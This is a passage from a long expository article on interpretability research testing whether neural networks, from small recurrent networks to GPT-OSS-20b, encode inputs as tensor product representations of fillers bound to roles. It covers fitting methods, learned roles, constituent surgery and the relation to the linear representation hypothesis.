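The formula is a linearly transformed TPR, and it needs W and b for two reasons. First, a plain TPR may not fit the size of the hidden state. Since 127 is prime, a hidden state of 127 numbers could be a plain TPR only if the fillers or the roles had one number each. In the letter experiments, the fillers and roles have 20 numbers each, and W compresses their 400 products to 64 numbers. Second, a network may hold the same information in coordinates that are rotated, stretched or shuffled. Later layers can easily undo these changes, so they make no real difference to the structure,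 but they would ruin a direct comparison. For one network that reversed digits, the formula's substitution accuracy was 99% with the matrix and 0.02% without it.

The same network also provided a check on Smolensky's theory. It handled sequences of up to six digits, so counting from the right gives six roles, whose vectors can be linearly independent only if they have at least six dimensions. Accuracy was 99% with six-dimensional role vectors and ten-dimensional filler vectors. It fell to 67% with five-dimensional role vectors and to 37% with four-dimensional ones, although the filler vectors were larger in both cases.

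### Why a good fit means more than a successful probe

The more common way to look for structure in a hidden state is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from that state, such as the third letter of the list. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not how the vector represents it or whether the network uses it. Networks sometimes fail at a task even when a probe can find all the information they need to succeed.

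DISCOVER works in the opposite direction. It starts from the symbols and has to produce the entire vector, or at least everything in it that the decoder uses. The test then uses the network's own decoder instead of a newly trained classifier.

This may not work. Multiplying out the formula gives each filler-role pair a vector, W(f ⊗ r), that must be the same in every list containing the pair. With left-to-right roles, for example, Q in first position must make the same contribution to Q M Z as to Q S. A recurrent network need not meet this constraint. It combines each letter with what it has already read through nonlinear functions, so Q's contribution could depend on all the letters around it. For lists of up to six letters, with positions counted from both ends, the formula must also cover about 321 million possible lists with only about 27,000 adjustable numbers.

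A good fit alone can't show that the network builds the vector for a pair from separate filler and role vectors. Showing this requires a test with pairs that weren't used in the fitting.

### Digit sequences

The first experiments used sequences of up to six digits. The researchers combined three kinds of encoder with three kinds of decoder. Both the encoders and the decoders worked from left to right, in both directions or along the branches of a tree. For each of the nine combinations, five networks were trained per task on four tasks. One task, interleaving, alternates between the two ends of the sequence, so that 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3 becomes 4, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5. The table shows the average substitution accuracy of the six role schemes described earlier for the networks that both read and wrote from left to right.

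| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree position | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 25% | 0% |
| Reversing | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| Interleaving | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 36% | 0% |
| Sorting | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% | 89% |

The roles depend on the task. Copying networks mostly use positions counted from the left and reversing networks positions counted from the right, while interleaving requires both. Sorting is the only task for which the original order is irrelevant, and for that task a bag-of-words role scheme does almost as well as any other.

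The best-fitting scheme also depended on the shape of the network. Some networks received a tree along with the digits and built their hidden states by following its branches. When they copied sequences, tree positions gave an accuracy of 96%, and no other scheme exceeded 10%. In mixed pairs, the decoder had more influence than the encoder. Tree positions reached 88% and bidirectional positions 9% with a left-to-right encoder and a tree-shaped decoder, but bidirectional positions reached 87% and tree positions 53% with a tree-shaped encoder and a left-to-right decoder. Tree-shaped decoders were also an exception to the result for sorting, as the bag of words reached at most 28% with them.

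No scheme fit one of the designs well. Its encoder and decoder each consisted of two networks, one for each direction. When it copied sequences, the best fit had an accuracy of only 18%. This network was also worse at the task itself, copying 83% of sequences correctly. It may have used roles that nobody tried, or encoded order in some other way. It may also have had no consistent code for order, perhaps because each half had only 30 units.

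### The sentence encoders of the time

*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* also applied the method to four published networks that turn an English sentence into a single vector. InferSent and SPINN were trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Skip-thought was trained to predict the sentences before and after a given one, and the Stanford sentiment model was trained to rate how positive film reviews are. SPINN and the sentiment model have a tree-shaped design.

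These encoders have no decoder to reconstruct the sentence, so the researchers needed a different test. They trained classifiers on the original sentence vectors, froze them, and counted how often they made the same prediction from the formula's vectors as from the originals. In the table, an error of 1 means that the formula fitted the encoder no better than it fitted random vectors. Agreement is measured on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has three possible answers. "Ordered" is the best-performing scheme other than the bag of words.

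| Encoder | Error, bag of words | Error, ordered | Agreement, bag of words | Agreement, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.19 | 0.16 | 71% | 77% |
| Skip-thought | 0.45 | 0.42 | 37% | 37% |
| Stanford sentiment model | 0.27 | 0.17 | 49% | 67% |
| SPINN | 0.25 | 0.18 | 58% | 76% |

On three other tasks (rating sentiment, recognizing paraphrases and scoring similarity), the choice of roles made no marked difference. The researchers suggested that the encoders represent a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure. This seems right for InferSent, but the tree-shaped encoders gain 18 points from tree positions, which is more than marginal. For Skip-thought, agreement was close to chance under every scheme, so the test provides little evidence about whether it encodes structure.

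Analogies between sentences gave some independent evidence. One of them was

(I see now) − (I see) = (you know now) − (you know)

With left-to-right roles, the shared words cancel and both sides reduce to "now" in third position. The words don't cancel with right-to-left roles, because adding "now" moves all the other words one place further from the end. Each analogy should therefore hold only for certain role schemes. The encoders came closest to satisfying the analogies that fit bidirectional roles and did worst on those that fit a bag of words. So they encoded some order, although this barely showed on the everyday tasks.

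The results from the sorting networks suggest why the structure was so weak. If a task can be done without word order, training puts little pressure on a network to encode word order. Another model that ignored word order completely could already determine with high accuracy whether one sentence follows from another.

### Letter lists in four architectures

Recurrent networks might have been a special case, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with lists of one to six letters and four kinds of network:

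- Multi-layer perceptrons receive the whole list at once, in six separate slots, and pass it through a fixed series of layers.
- Gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, read one letter at a time.
- Transformers produce one vector for each letter, and their decoder can consult all of them.
- Bottleneck transformers are the same except that the decoder sees only the vector at the first letter, which therefore has to hold the entire list.

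McCoy and colleagues designed the bottleneck version for this purpose. In an ordinary transformer, each vector may need to represent only its own letter and position, so they fitted each vector with a single filler-role pair. That is a much easier test than fitting a vector that combines six pairs.

McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks of each kind to copy lists, ten to reverse them and ten to interleave them. All 120 learned their task almost perfectly. The researchers then fitted each network using the same role schemes as before, except tree positions. In the list Q M Z C, for example, the letter M is second from the left and third from the right, so its bidirectional role, counting from zero, is (1, 2). Its neighbour role is Q_Z, and in the bag-of-words scheme every letter has the same role.

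With bidirectional roles, the substitution accuracy was at least 99.98% for each of the ten GRUs that reversed lists. In the other settings, the average over ten networks was above 99%, except for the bottleneck transformers that reversed lists, which averaged 97.3%.

A good fit with bidirectional roles doesn't show that a network counts from both ends. A role such as (1, 2) contains both the left-to-right and the right-to-left position, so the fit can succeed using only one of them. The one-way schemes are more informative. As with the digits, left-to-right roles generally worked better for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing, and in most of the interleaving networks neither was enough.

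Among the four architectures, the GRU provides the most striking evidence. Its fit is near-perfect even though it has to work out positions from the order in which the letters arrive. The transformers, by contrast, receive a vector for each position as part of their input. The perceptron's six input slots are registers, which are already a simple kind of TPR, and the hidden state that McCoy and colleagues examined comes after only one nonlinear step.

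### Is the formula just flexible enough to fit anything?

A formula with more adjustable numbers usually fits any data better, but that doesn't explain these results. Neighbour roles did worse than bidirectional roles in all 12 combinations of task and architecture, even though there are far more of them. There are 729 neighbour roles, because each side of a letter can have any of 26 letters or the edge of the list, and only 21 bidirectional roles for lists of up to six letters. The two one-way schemes have six roles each, yet their accuracies often differed widely.

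Neighbour roles are at a disadvantage because they are not faithful. For example, the lists A A A B A A and A A B A A A consist of the same pairs. But such confusions require several repeated letters, so they can affect only a small share of the lists.

The bag of words failed on all three tasks, as it should, because they all depend on input order. To check that the scheme can succeed when input order doesn't matter, McCoy and colleagues trained the same four architectures to sort letters alphabetically, and the bag of words fitted all four at least reasonably well.

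For most of the architectures, however, bidirectional roles still did better than this scheme, so the networks had kept some information about an order they didn't need. The fits were also looser than before. The best scheme for the GRUs reached 93.5%. The best scheme for the ordinary transformers gave each letter its place in the alphabetical order as its role, and it reached 87.1%. These networks may combine several kinds of role, or they may follow the TPR formula only roughly.

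Some experiments replaced the tensor product with other binding operations. For a network that reversed digits, multiplying fillers and roles number by number worked as well as the tensor product, with an accuracy of 99%, once the vectors had 60 numbers instead of 20. Circular convolution reached 96% with right-to-left roles but only 7% with bidirectional ones. These results support filler-role binding in general more than the full tensor product in particular.

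### Learning the roles automatically

Researchers can easily guess which roles a network might use for lists of letters, but every guess may be wrong for more complicated inputs. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a component called ROLE that also learns the role scheme. ROLE is a recurrent network that reads the whole input and gives each word a weighted mix of roles from a dictionary of 50. Extra terms in its training objective favor using one role per word and not giving two words the same role. These terms can't affect the representations of the network under study, because its training is already finished.

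One test of ROLE used a GRU that had learned SCAN, the task of turning commands into actions. In SCAN, "jump opposite left" means turn left, turn left, jump. The GRU got 98.5% of the test commands right, but the usual role schemes fitted it badly. Substitution accuracy was 44% with neighbour roles, 11% with bidirectional roles and below 7% with the others. With learned roles, it was 94.8%.

ROLE could blend several roles for a word to reach that figure, and a blend could carry many kinds of information about the rest of the command. A stricter version of the test is more convincing. Soulos and colleagues kept only the strongest role for each word and fitted a new formula with these fixed labels, which still reached 92.4%.

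ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles, and Soulos and colleagues worked out by hand when it used each one. In "jump around left after walk thrice", the roles are:

| jump | around | left | after | walk | thrice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 36 | 8 | 17 | 4 | 46 |

Role 17 occurs only in commands with "after", so its presence signals that the command has two parts and that the decoder must carry out the second one first. Role 8 marks the last word before "after", and role 46 marks the last word of the command. These positions are useful to the decoder because "twice" and "thrice" always come at the end of a part, so a part whose last word is neither contains no repetition.

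The full description has 47 rules and correctly predicts every role for 98.7% of the commands. Many of the rules are odd. For instance, the first word after "after" can have role 4, 10 or 17, depending on what follows it. Nobody would have guessed this scheme, which is a good reason to learn it instead. Soulos and colleagues suggest that its complexity might explain why networks like this one often fail on SCAN commands that differ from their training data. A simpler scheme might extend to new commands more easily, but they didn't test this.

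Learned roles gave the lowest fitting error for each of the four sentence encoders except Skip-thought, but the bag of words usually had a similar error. For InferSent, the bag-of-words error was only 7% higher than the error with learned roles. Soulos and colleagues concluded that they had still found no evidence of compositional structure in these encoders. They also mention a more encouraging result by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, who had applied the original method to BERT, an early transformer language model. Tree positions fitted the single vector conventionally used to represent the whole sentence better than the other schemes they tried.

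### Constituent surgery

Substitution accuracy tests the hidden state as a whole. If the network really treats it as a sum of filler-role pairs, it should also be possible to replace one pair and leave the others alone. Soulos and colleagues introduced a test of this kind, called constituent surgery. To change a filler from f to g in the role r, the method takes the network's own hidden state h and computes

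h′ = h − W(f ⊗ r) + W(g ⊗ r)

The offset b doesn't appear because it is the same before and after the change. The decoder then receives the edited vector and should respond as if the input had contained g.

If W leaves the numbers unchanged and b is zero, the string AB from the earlier two-letter example has the vector (1, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Subtracting B in second position, (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), leaves (1, 0, 0, 0). Adding A in second position, (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), then gives (1.6, 0.8, 0, 0), the vector for AA. In a real network, W spreads each pair over the whole hidden state, so the edit changes every number in it by a precise amount.

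Surgery is a different test from substitution because it edits the network's own hidden state instead of replacing it with the formula's prediction. A hidden state consists of the part that the formula predicts and a remainder that it misses, which substitution discards and surgery keeps. This remainder comes from the old input, so if it held important information about the replaced element, the decoder would receive conflicting information and the edit could fail.

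In SCAN, changing one word can change the roles of others. An edit that turns "jump opposite left" into "jump around left" must remove "opposite" from role 2 and put "around" in role 3. It must also move "left" from role 26 to role 22, because the direction word has a different role after "around". The decoder's output should then change from two left turns and a jump to a series of alternating turns and jumps.

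Soulos and colleagues also made several edits in a row. Starting from "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", they replaced "run" with "look", "jump" with "walk", "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice" and "opposite" with "around". The decoder produced the correct actions after each of the five changes, and across the test set its accuracy stayed high even after many edits. They did not replace "and" or "after", because this would change most of the roles in the command.

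McCoy and colleagues performed surgery on the letter-list networks, using the vectors they had fitted with bidirectional roles. For example, a network that reverses lists turns W X C into C X W. Subtracting the vector for C in last position and adding the one for D should make the decoder produce D X W. They tested 1,000 such edits, and accuracy was nearly perfect for copying, reversing and interleaving in perceptrons, GRUs and bottleneck transformers. They left out the ordinary transformers, where each vector holds only one pair and an edit would simply overwrite it.

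Other methods of editing hidden states usually derive the edit from the network's responses to other inputs. Patching copies part of one hidden state into another, and steering adds a vector that often comes from averaging over many examples. Constituent surgery instead calculates the edit from the fitted formula. The formula was fitted only to match complete hidden states, so its success at replacing single letters was not guaranteed.

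## Do large language models represent structure this way?

The letter-list networks were small, and each learned a single task that depended on order. Large language models learn from ordinary text, and their training doesn't require them to encode a whole sentence in one vector. McCoy and colleagues first examined the vector at the end of a sentence or list in seven large language models. They then replaced all the vectors for a problem in one model and checked whether it still solved the problem.

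### Reading a sentence back from its final period

In these models a token's vector can't draw on later tokens, so the period is the first token whose vector can contain information about the whole sentence. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested how well the preceding text can be reconstructed from a single token's vector. Reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation marks and worst from nouns.

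The seven models were Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. Anyone can download their weights, so researchers can inspect their hidden states. McCoy and colleagues recorded the period's vector, which has between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers, at five layers of each model. They used three kinds of text:

- lists of three to five different nouns, such as "lion, trouble, kindness", from a vocabulary of 300
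- simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with 80 occupations and 16 verbs
- complex sentences with passives, relative clauses or two clauses, such as "When the runner avoided the magician, the sailor hired the photographer"

Unlike the letter-list networks, a language model has no decoder that turns a period's vector back into a sentence, so the researchers trained a separate one for each model and layer. Each decoder was a six-layer transformer that received only this vector and had to reproduce the text word for word. The decoders got every simple sentence right at every layer of every model. Their accuracy was typically above 85% for lists and above 50% for complex sentences, with a single wrong word counted as a failure.

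They then fitted a TPR to the period vectors with DISCOVER and gave the fitted vectors to the decoder. For lists, bidirectional roles worked about as well as the model's own vectors. Roles based on the preceding word did much worse, even though there were 301 of them, compared with 12 bidirectional roles. Both schemes are faithful here because no list repeats a word. For simple sentences, the roles of subject, verb and object gave perfect substitution accuracy.

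Simple sentences can't show whether these roles are grammatical or just positions, because the subject is always the second word. In complex sentences, grammatical role and position don't always match. The syntactic scheme defined each word's role by its chain of grammatical relations up to the main verb, such as "adjective of the subject of the main verb". Bidirectional roles, which give only a word's position from each end of the sentence, consistently did better.

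Linear positions might have worked best because the decoder's task was to write out words in order. To check this, McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead. Bidirectional roles still worked best. The period's vector apparently encodes mainly the order of the words, and a decoder can derive the grammar from it. This surprised the researchers, since earlier studies had found a good deal of syntax in language models. They suggested that the vectors of other tokens might encode the syntax.

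### Why the fitted vectors worked better than the real ones

Although the decoder had been trained on the model's own vectors, it often did much better with the fitted vectors for complex sentences. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder's accuracy was 96% with the fitted vectors and 71% with the model's own.

McCoy and colleagues think that the period vectors follow the TPR formula only roughly, that the decoder learns to rely on this structure, and that deviations from it cause mistakes. On this account, the fitted vectors have the same structure without the deviations. This is plausible because the fit estimates the contribution of "spy" as second word from all the sentences with "spy" in that position, so anything peculiar to one sentence tends to average out.

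The formula also has an advantage unrelated to precision, because it receives the words and their positions directly, whereas the language model has to carry them forward to the period. If the model records the third noun of a long sentence only weakly, the fitted vector still contains that noun at full strength. Some of the 25 points may come from information that the model's own vector had partly lost.

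The deviations may also be useful to the model. A language model uses the vector at a period to predict what comes next, so the vector probably contains information about the topic or the likely next word that isn't a sum of separate contributions from each word. This information would interfere with a decoder designed to recover only the words. The model computes essentially the same vector each time it processes the same text, so the interference isn't random noise.

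Results from Zhang and McCoy fit this explanation. They used sentences that differed only in subject, verb and object, and fitted TPRs to the last-layer period vectors of three language models. The fits explained between 64% and 74% of the variance, so even in these very simple sentences, at least a quarter of the variation came from something other than the three fitted pairs. For three embedding models, which are trained to produce a single vector for a whole text, the fits explained between 90% and 94%.

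All three explanations may be partly right. Each implies that the decoder relies on the part of the vector that the formula captures, but they differ on whether the rest of the vector is imprecision or further content. A decoder trained on more sentences might learn to ignore some of the interference, which would shrink the gap.

### Replacing the vectors for a whole problem

The period experiments show that a new decoder can use the structure, but not that the language model does. McCoy and colleagues therefore had GPT-OSS-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, perform six tasks itself. The table gives simplified examples; most of the real sentences were longer.

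| Task | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. Which of four conclusions follows? | No gamblers are agents. |
| Code execution | What does a Python function that puts Q in front of a list return for S, M, V? | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The economists stopped the tourists. | The economists stop the tourists. |
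| Question | The poet would visit the spy. | Would the poet visit the spy? |

Without any intervention, GPT-OSS solved 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passives and more than 96% of the problems in each of the other tasks.

Every prompt began with at least one worked example. The researchers didn't change the vectors for this part, because they were the same for every problem. They replaced the vectors for the problem and for a few formatting tokens after it at all 25 layers, computing the new vectors with a separate formula fitted to each layer. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer, using its own layers for any calculation it did while writing.

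This test needs a more elaborate role scheme, because each token has its own vector and may hold information about earlier tokens. The best-performing scheme gives every role two parts: the position of the word that the information is about, and the position of the token that holds it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains three pairs:

- "the" as the subject's determiner, held at the verb
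- "spy" as the subject noun, held at the verb
- "helped" as the verb, held at the verb

The vector at "poet" also contains "spy", but in a different role, "subject noun, held at the object noun". Two-part roles let the same word affect later tokens differently. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, "tall" describes the poet, not the spy, so it should change the vectors at "poet" and "spy" in different ways. Attention is similarly flexible, because the information one token receives from another depends on both tokens.

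The positions depend on the task. In the language tasks they are grammatical, and in the code task one of them is "second element of the list y". A digit's position in an arithmetic problem includes whether the digit is negative and which operators come before it, since multiplication must be done first.

On all six tasks, this scheme gave the highest substitution accuracy and came close to GPT-OSS's normal performance. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector holds only its own token did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine information about several tokens.

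The scheme might do better partly because it has more roles. In five of the six tasks, it had more than the best alternative that used only linear positions. But in the syllogisms it had fewer, 1,772 against 1,956, and still did better. In the code task, a simpler scheme with 99 task-specific roles, one per vector, slightly outperformed one with 1,329 linear roles. The evidence is weakest for the three language tasks, where the linear scheme did nearly as well with fewer roles.

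### Surgery on language models

Constituent surgery, which subtracts one fitted filler-role pair and adds another, tests more directly whether these parts affect a model's behaviour. McCoy and colleagues first used it on the period vectors, replacing one word in a five-word list or one noun in a two-clause sentence. The decoder produced the edited text almost as reliably as it had decoded the unedited vectors.

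They then tried 31 kinds of surgery on GPT-OSS, with 100 edits of each kind, and the average accuracy was 90.3%. One kind changes a number in an arithmetic problem. For −2 + 3 × −4 the answer is −14, and changing the 3 to an 8 should make it −34. The vectors before the 3 can stay as they are, because those tokens can't draw on later ones. From the 3 onwards, the role scheme implies that every vector contains a pair with 3 as its filler. For each such token t, the edit is

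h<sub>t</sub>′ = h<sub>t</sub> − W(f<sub>3</sub> ⊗ r<sub>t</sub>) + W(f<sub>8</sub> ⊗ r<sub>t</sub>)

where f<sub>3</sub> and f<sub>8</sub> are the filler vectors for the two digits and r<sub>t</sub> is the role "second number, held at t". At the multiplication sign, for example, r<sub>t</sub> is "second number, held at the second operator". The edit is repeated at each layer with the vectors fitted to that layer. GPT-OSS gave the intended answer after 97.8% of these edits.

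Some filler edits in the code task changed the answer more drastically. Switching the function the program called worked 95% of the time, and switching the list it applied that function to worked 96%.

Surgery can also keep the filler and change its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the edit removes "polite" as the object's adjective and adds it as the subject's adjective. When GPT-OSS converts the sentence to the present tense, it should now write "The polite economists stop the tourists." Moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2% of the time. Moving a relative clause worked 95.8% of the time, even though a verb in the answer sometimes had to change from singular to plural.

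The researchers also repeated the surgery changing only the edited word's vectors and not those of later tokens. Filler edits still worked almost as well, but role edits became much less accurate. The researchers concluded that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at that word's own token but spreads information about structure over many tokens.

The two-part roles show why a local role edit would fail. In the original sentence, the vector at "tourists" contains "polite" as the object's adjective, and the vector at "economists" contains no adjective. If surgery changes only the vector at "polite", the vectors at the two nouns still match the original sentence, so GPT-OSS receives conflicting information about which noun the adjective describes. A local filler edit also leaves traces of the old word in other vectors, but the model can apparently still get the new word from the vector at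 that word's own token.

Unlike the original transformer, GPT-OSS does not add a vector for each position to its input, so role edits cannot simply be changing built-in position vectors. It uses positions only when attention compares tokens, so any information about position in its hidden states must have developed in training.

A role edit could still work by changing the adjective's place in the word order and not its place in the grammar. To find out, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that make the same change to the word order. Both of these edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place:

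- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian"
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian"

The first edit moves the adjective out of a phrase attached to the subject and onto the object. The second moves it from the object into a phrase attached to the object. If only word order mattered, the vectors calculated for one edit should also work on the other sentence.

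The mismatched edits mostly failed. Across eight such comparisons, edits applied to the right sentence worked 94% to 100% of the time. Of the 16 mismatched combinations, 12 worked at most 7% of the time, and the other four, all involving relative clauses, worked 38% to 61% of the time. The roles in these tasks are therefore at least partly grammatical, but some representations of relative clauses may mix grammar with word order. This is better evidence for grammatical roles than the small difference in substitution accuracy.

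The examples that McCoy and colleagues describe in detail average about 96% accuracy, so the remaining kinds of surgery must average below the overall 90.3%. Some failures may reflect the difficulty of the tasks, since GPT-OSS solves only 76% of the syllogisms even without surgery.

Zhang and McCoy compared calculated edits with ordinary patching, which copies a vector from another input. They gave three language models a sentence such as "the actor will see the student" and had them complete its passive version, "the student will be seen by the". Patching in a vector from the same sentence with "linguist" in place of "actor" can make the model answer "linguist". Zhang and McCoy also calculated the replacement vector from a fitted TPR, without running the model on the second sentence. The two methods had almost identical effects across all combinations of layer and token, with correlations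 above 0.999, so the fitted TPR predicts both where a patch will work and where it won't.

### Are the pairs composed or stored whole?

These results don't rule out the possibility that a network stores every pair, such as "spy as subject", as a separate, unrelated vector. The fitted formula can imitate such a network if its filler and role vectors are large enough. For example, if each filler and each role has its own vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, then each tensor product also has a single 1, in a position that no other pair uses, so the matrix W can assign any vector to each pair. The vectors were large enough for this in the list experiments with language models, which used filler vectors of 300 numbers for 300 nouns and role vectors of 100 numbers for 12 roles.

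McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs when they fitted the formula. In the letter-list experiments, they fitted it only to lists that did not have A in first position, C in third or D in fourth, though these letters appeared in other positions. If the network composes its pairs, the formula can predict the vector for C in third position by combining what was fitted for C with what was fitted for third position. If the network stores its pairs whole, the fit contains no information about that vector. The network itself had seen all the pairs in training, so the experiment tests how it represents familiar combinations, not how it would handle new ones.

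### What guessing could achieve

Even if the pairs are stored whole, the decoder may sometimes produce the right answer by elimination. Suppose a network copies the list A M C D Q W, in which A, C and D are in withheld positions. The formula can place M, Q and W correctly. At best, the decoder also receives enough information to identify the other three letters, but not to place them. Those letters can fill the three remaining places in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, only one of which is right, so the chance of success is 1/6.

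With n withheld pairs, the best possible accuracy without composition is 1/n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This gives 100% for one withheld pair, 50% for two, 17% for three and 4% for four. Success on a single withheld pair is therefore not evidence of composition, because the one remaining letter can only go in the one remaining place.

The baseline is deliberately generous. If the decoder picked each missing letter at random from the whole alphabet, its chance of getting every letter right with three withheld pairs would be 1 in 17,576.

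The researchers checked the method on two artificial encoders whose structure they knew. One produced TPRs, and the other used a random, unrelated vector for each pair. When no pairs were withheld, the formula fitted both well, confirming that a good fit in this case doesn't distinguish them. When pairs were withheld, it still worked for the TPR encoder but failed completely for the other.

### Where the results beat the baseline

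A fit that treats every pair separately can't be expected to predict new pairs correctly, even if the network composes them. The researchers therefore added a penalty that pushes unneeded dimensions of the filler and role vectors to zero. This leaves the formula less room to represent each pair separately, so it is more likely to reuse what the pairs have in common. They chose the strength of the penalty using one set of withheld pairs and ran the final test on another. The table shows results from the first set, with two withheld pairs per problem and a baseline of 50%. These results may be slightly inflated, because the penalty was chosen to work best on the same pairs.

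| Network and task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 77% | 98% |
| GRU, interleaving | 70% | 88% |
| Bottleneck transformer, interleaving | 54% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS, code execution | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, each language task | 100% | 100% |

In the final test on lists of letters, when larger numbers of pairs were withheld, average accuracy was well above the baseline for every combination of network and task except the ordinary transformer that interleaved lists. This is puzzling, because the same kind of network had scored 100% on the pairs used to choose the penalty. In some other settings, accuracy varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

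When all five words of a list were in withheld positions, the penalty raised the fits for the period vectors from 0% to 86% for Gemma and OLMo and from 0% to 90% for Llama. The baseline was less than 1%. In the final test, all seven models were well above the baseline at their middle layers, but some were at or below it at the first layer.

Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test on recurrent networks that copied or reversed six numbers. When sequences contained withheld pairs, substitution accuracy was 100% for the simplest networks and between 82% and 96% for the others. But elimination could explain much of this accuracy, because a test sequence needed to contain only one withheld pair. The formula's close fit is better evidence, because elimination can't help the formula predict an unfamiliar vector. On average, the variance explained by the formula fell only from 95% to 93% when sequences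 contained withheld pairs. For three sentence-embedding models, it fell from 97% to 95% when a sentence contained a noun in a withheld role.

GPT-OSS was well above the baseline in five of its six tasks. The baseline is less suitable for some of these tasks than for copying. For example, a syllogism has four possible answers, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time, more than the 17% baseline for three withheld pairs. The 94% in the table is still far above both figures.

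Arithmetic was the task that failed, and its baseline is, if anything, too low, because swapping the two numbers in a multiplication doesn't change the answer. A shortage of examples may explain the failure. The task has only ten digits and three places for a number, and the researchers withheld three digits from each place, so the formula could learn about a withheld digit from just two other places. GPT-OSS may also store partial results, such as the product of two numbers, which no sum of separate contributions from the digits could reproduce. The small drop of 2.36 points in the earlier arithmetic test shows that a sum of pair vectors is enough for combinations in the fitting data, but not that GPT-OSS composes those vectors from digits and positions.

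## What does this account add to the idea that concepts are directions?

Most researchers who interpret language models start from a simpler idea than TPRs. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that a network encodes each concept as a direction and a hidden state as a sum of such directions:

h = a<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + …

Here v<sub>1</sub> is a vector of length 1 for the first concept, and the number a<sub>1</sub> is the concept's strength. If the directions are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of h and v<sub>1</sub> is close to a<sub>1</sub>, so the concept's strength is easy to read. The strength is also easy to change. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge.

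*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 16 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025. Most of them rely on a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions. No experiment could refute this version, because it allows for features that aren't directions. The strong version, that all features are directions, already has counterexamples. The survey therefore recommends testing one feature at a time, in a particular model, layer and dataset. It also distinguishes between the claim that a linear map can read the feature from the hidden state and the claim that the model uses the feature.

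A plain sum of concepts doesn't record how they are arranged, just as the sum of the word vectors for "cats chase dogs" doesn't record which animals do the chasing. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) collects several decades of proposed solutions, including TPRs, and calls on researchers to find out which of these mechanisms real networks use.

### A direction for every pair

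The hypothesis can account for arrangement if each direction stands for a concept in a role, such as "cats as subject" or "cats as object", instead of a single concept. But V words and R roles would then require V × R directions, whereas a TPR requires V filler vectors and R role vectors. For 10,000 words and 50 roles, that is 500,000 directions compared with 10,050 vectors.

This comparison overstates the TPR's saving because it leaves out the matrix W, which turns tensor products into hidden states. Suppose that hidden states have 5,000 numbers, filler vectors have 300 and role vectors have 50. Storing a separate direction for each pair then takes 2.5 billion numbers, while the TPR takes 78 million, of which 75 million are in W. The saving is still large, but it depends on having many more pairs than W has columns.

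A list of 500,000 separate directions also doesn't show what the pairs have in common, for example that "cats as subject" and "cats as object" involve the same animal, or that "cats as subject" and "dogs as subject" involve the same role.

A TPR is also a sum of directions, one for each filler-role pair, given by W(f ⊗ r). The TPR account adds that, for a given role, a single matrix turns every filler's vector into the direction for that filler in that role. If A is the matrix for subjects and B the matrix for objects, then "cats chase dogs" contains A f<sub>cats</sub> + B f<sub>dogs</sub>. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss this form separately as additive matrix binding. In a TPR, the role vectors determine the matrices, so similar roles have similar matrices.

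If networks bind concepts in this way, standard methods for finding directions could give confusing results. Wattenberg and Viégas show that such a method would find 2m directions in sums of the form x + Ay, where x and y are made from the same m concepts. They call the duplicates echo features. In a compressed tensor product of x and y, the method could find as many as m<sup>2</sup> directions. Real models show something similar. A small language model that Trenton Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 had no single feature for English prepositions, but it had one for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. These methods might miss a combination that rarely occurs in the data.

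### A board game as a test case

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on the moves of 20 million games. It learned to predict legal moves without being told that there was a board. The following year, Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to read the board from the transformer's hidden states with linear probes. The probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's. So whether a feature looks linear can depend on how the investigator defines it.

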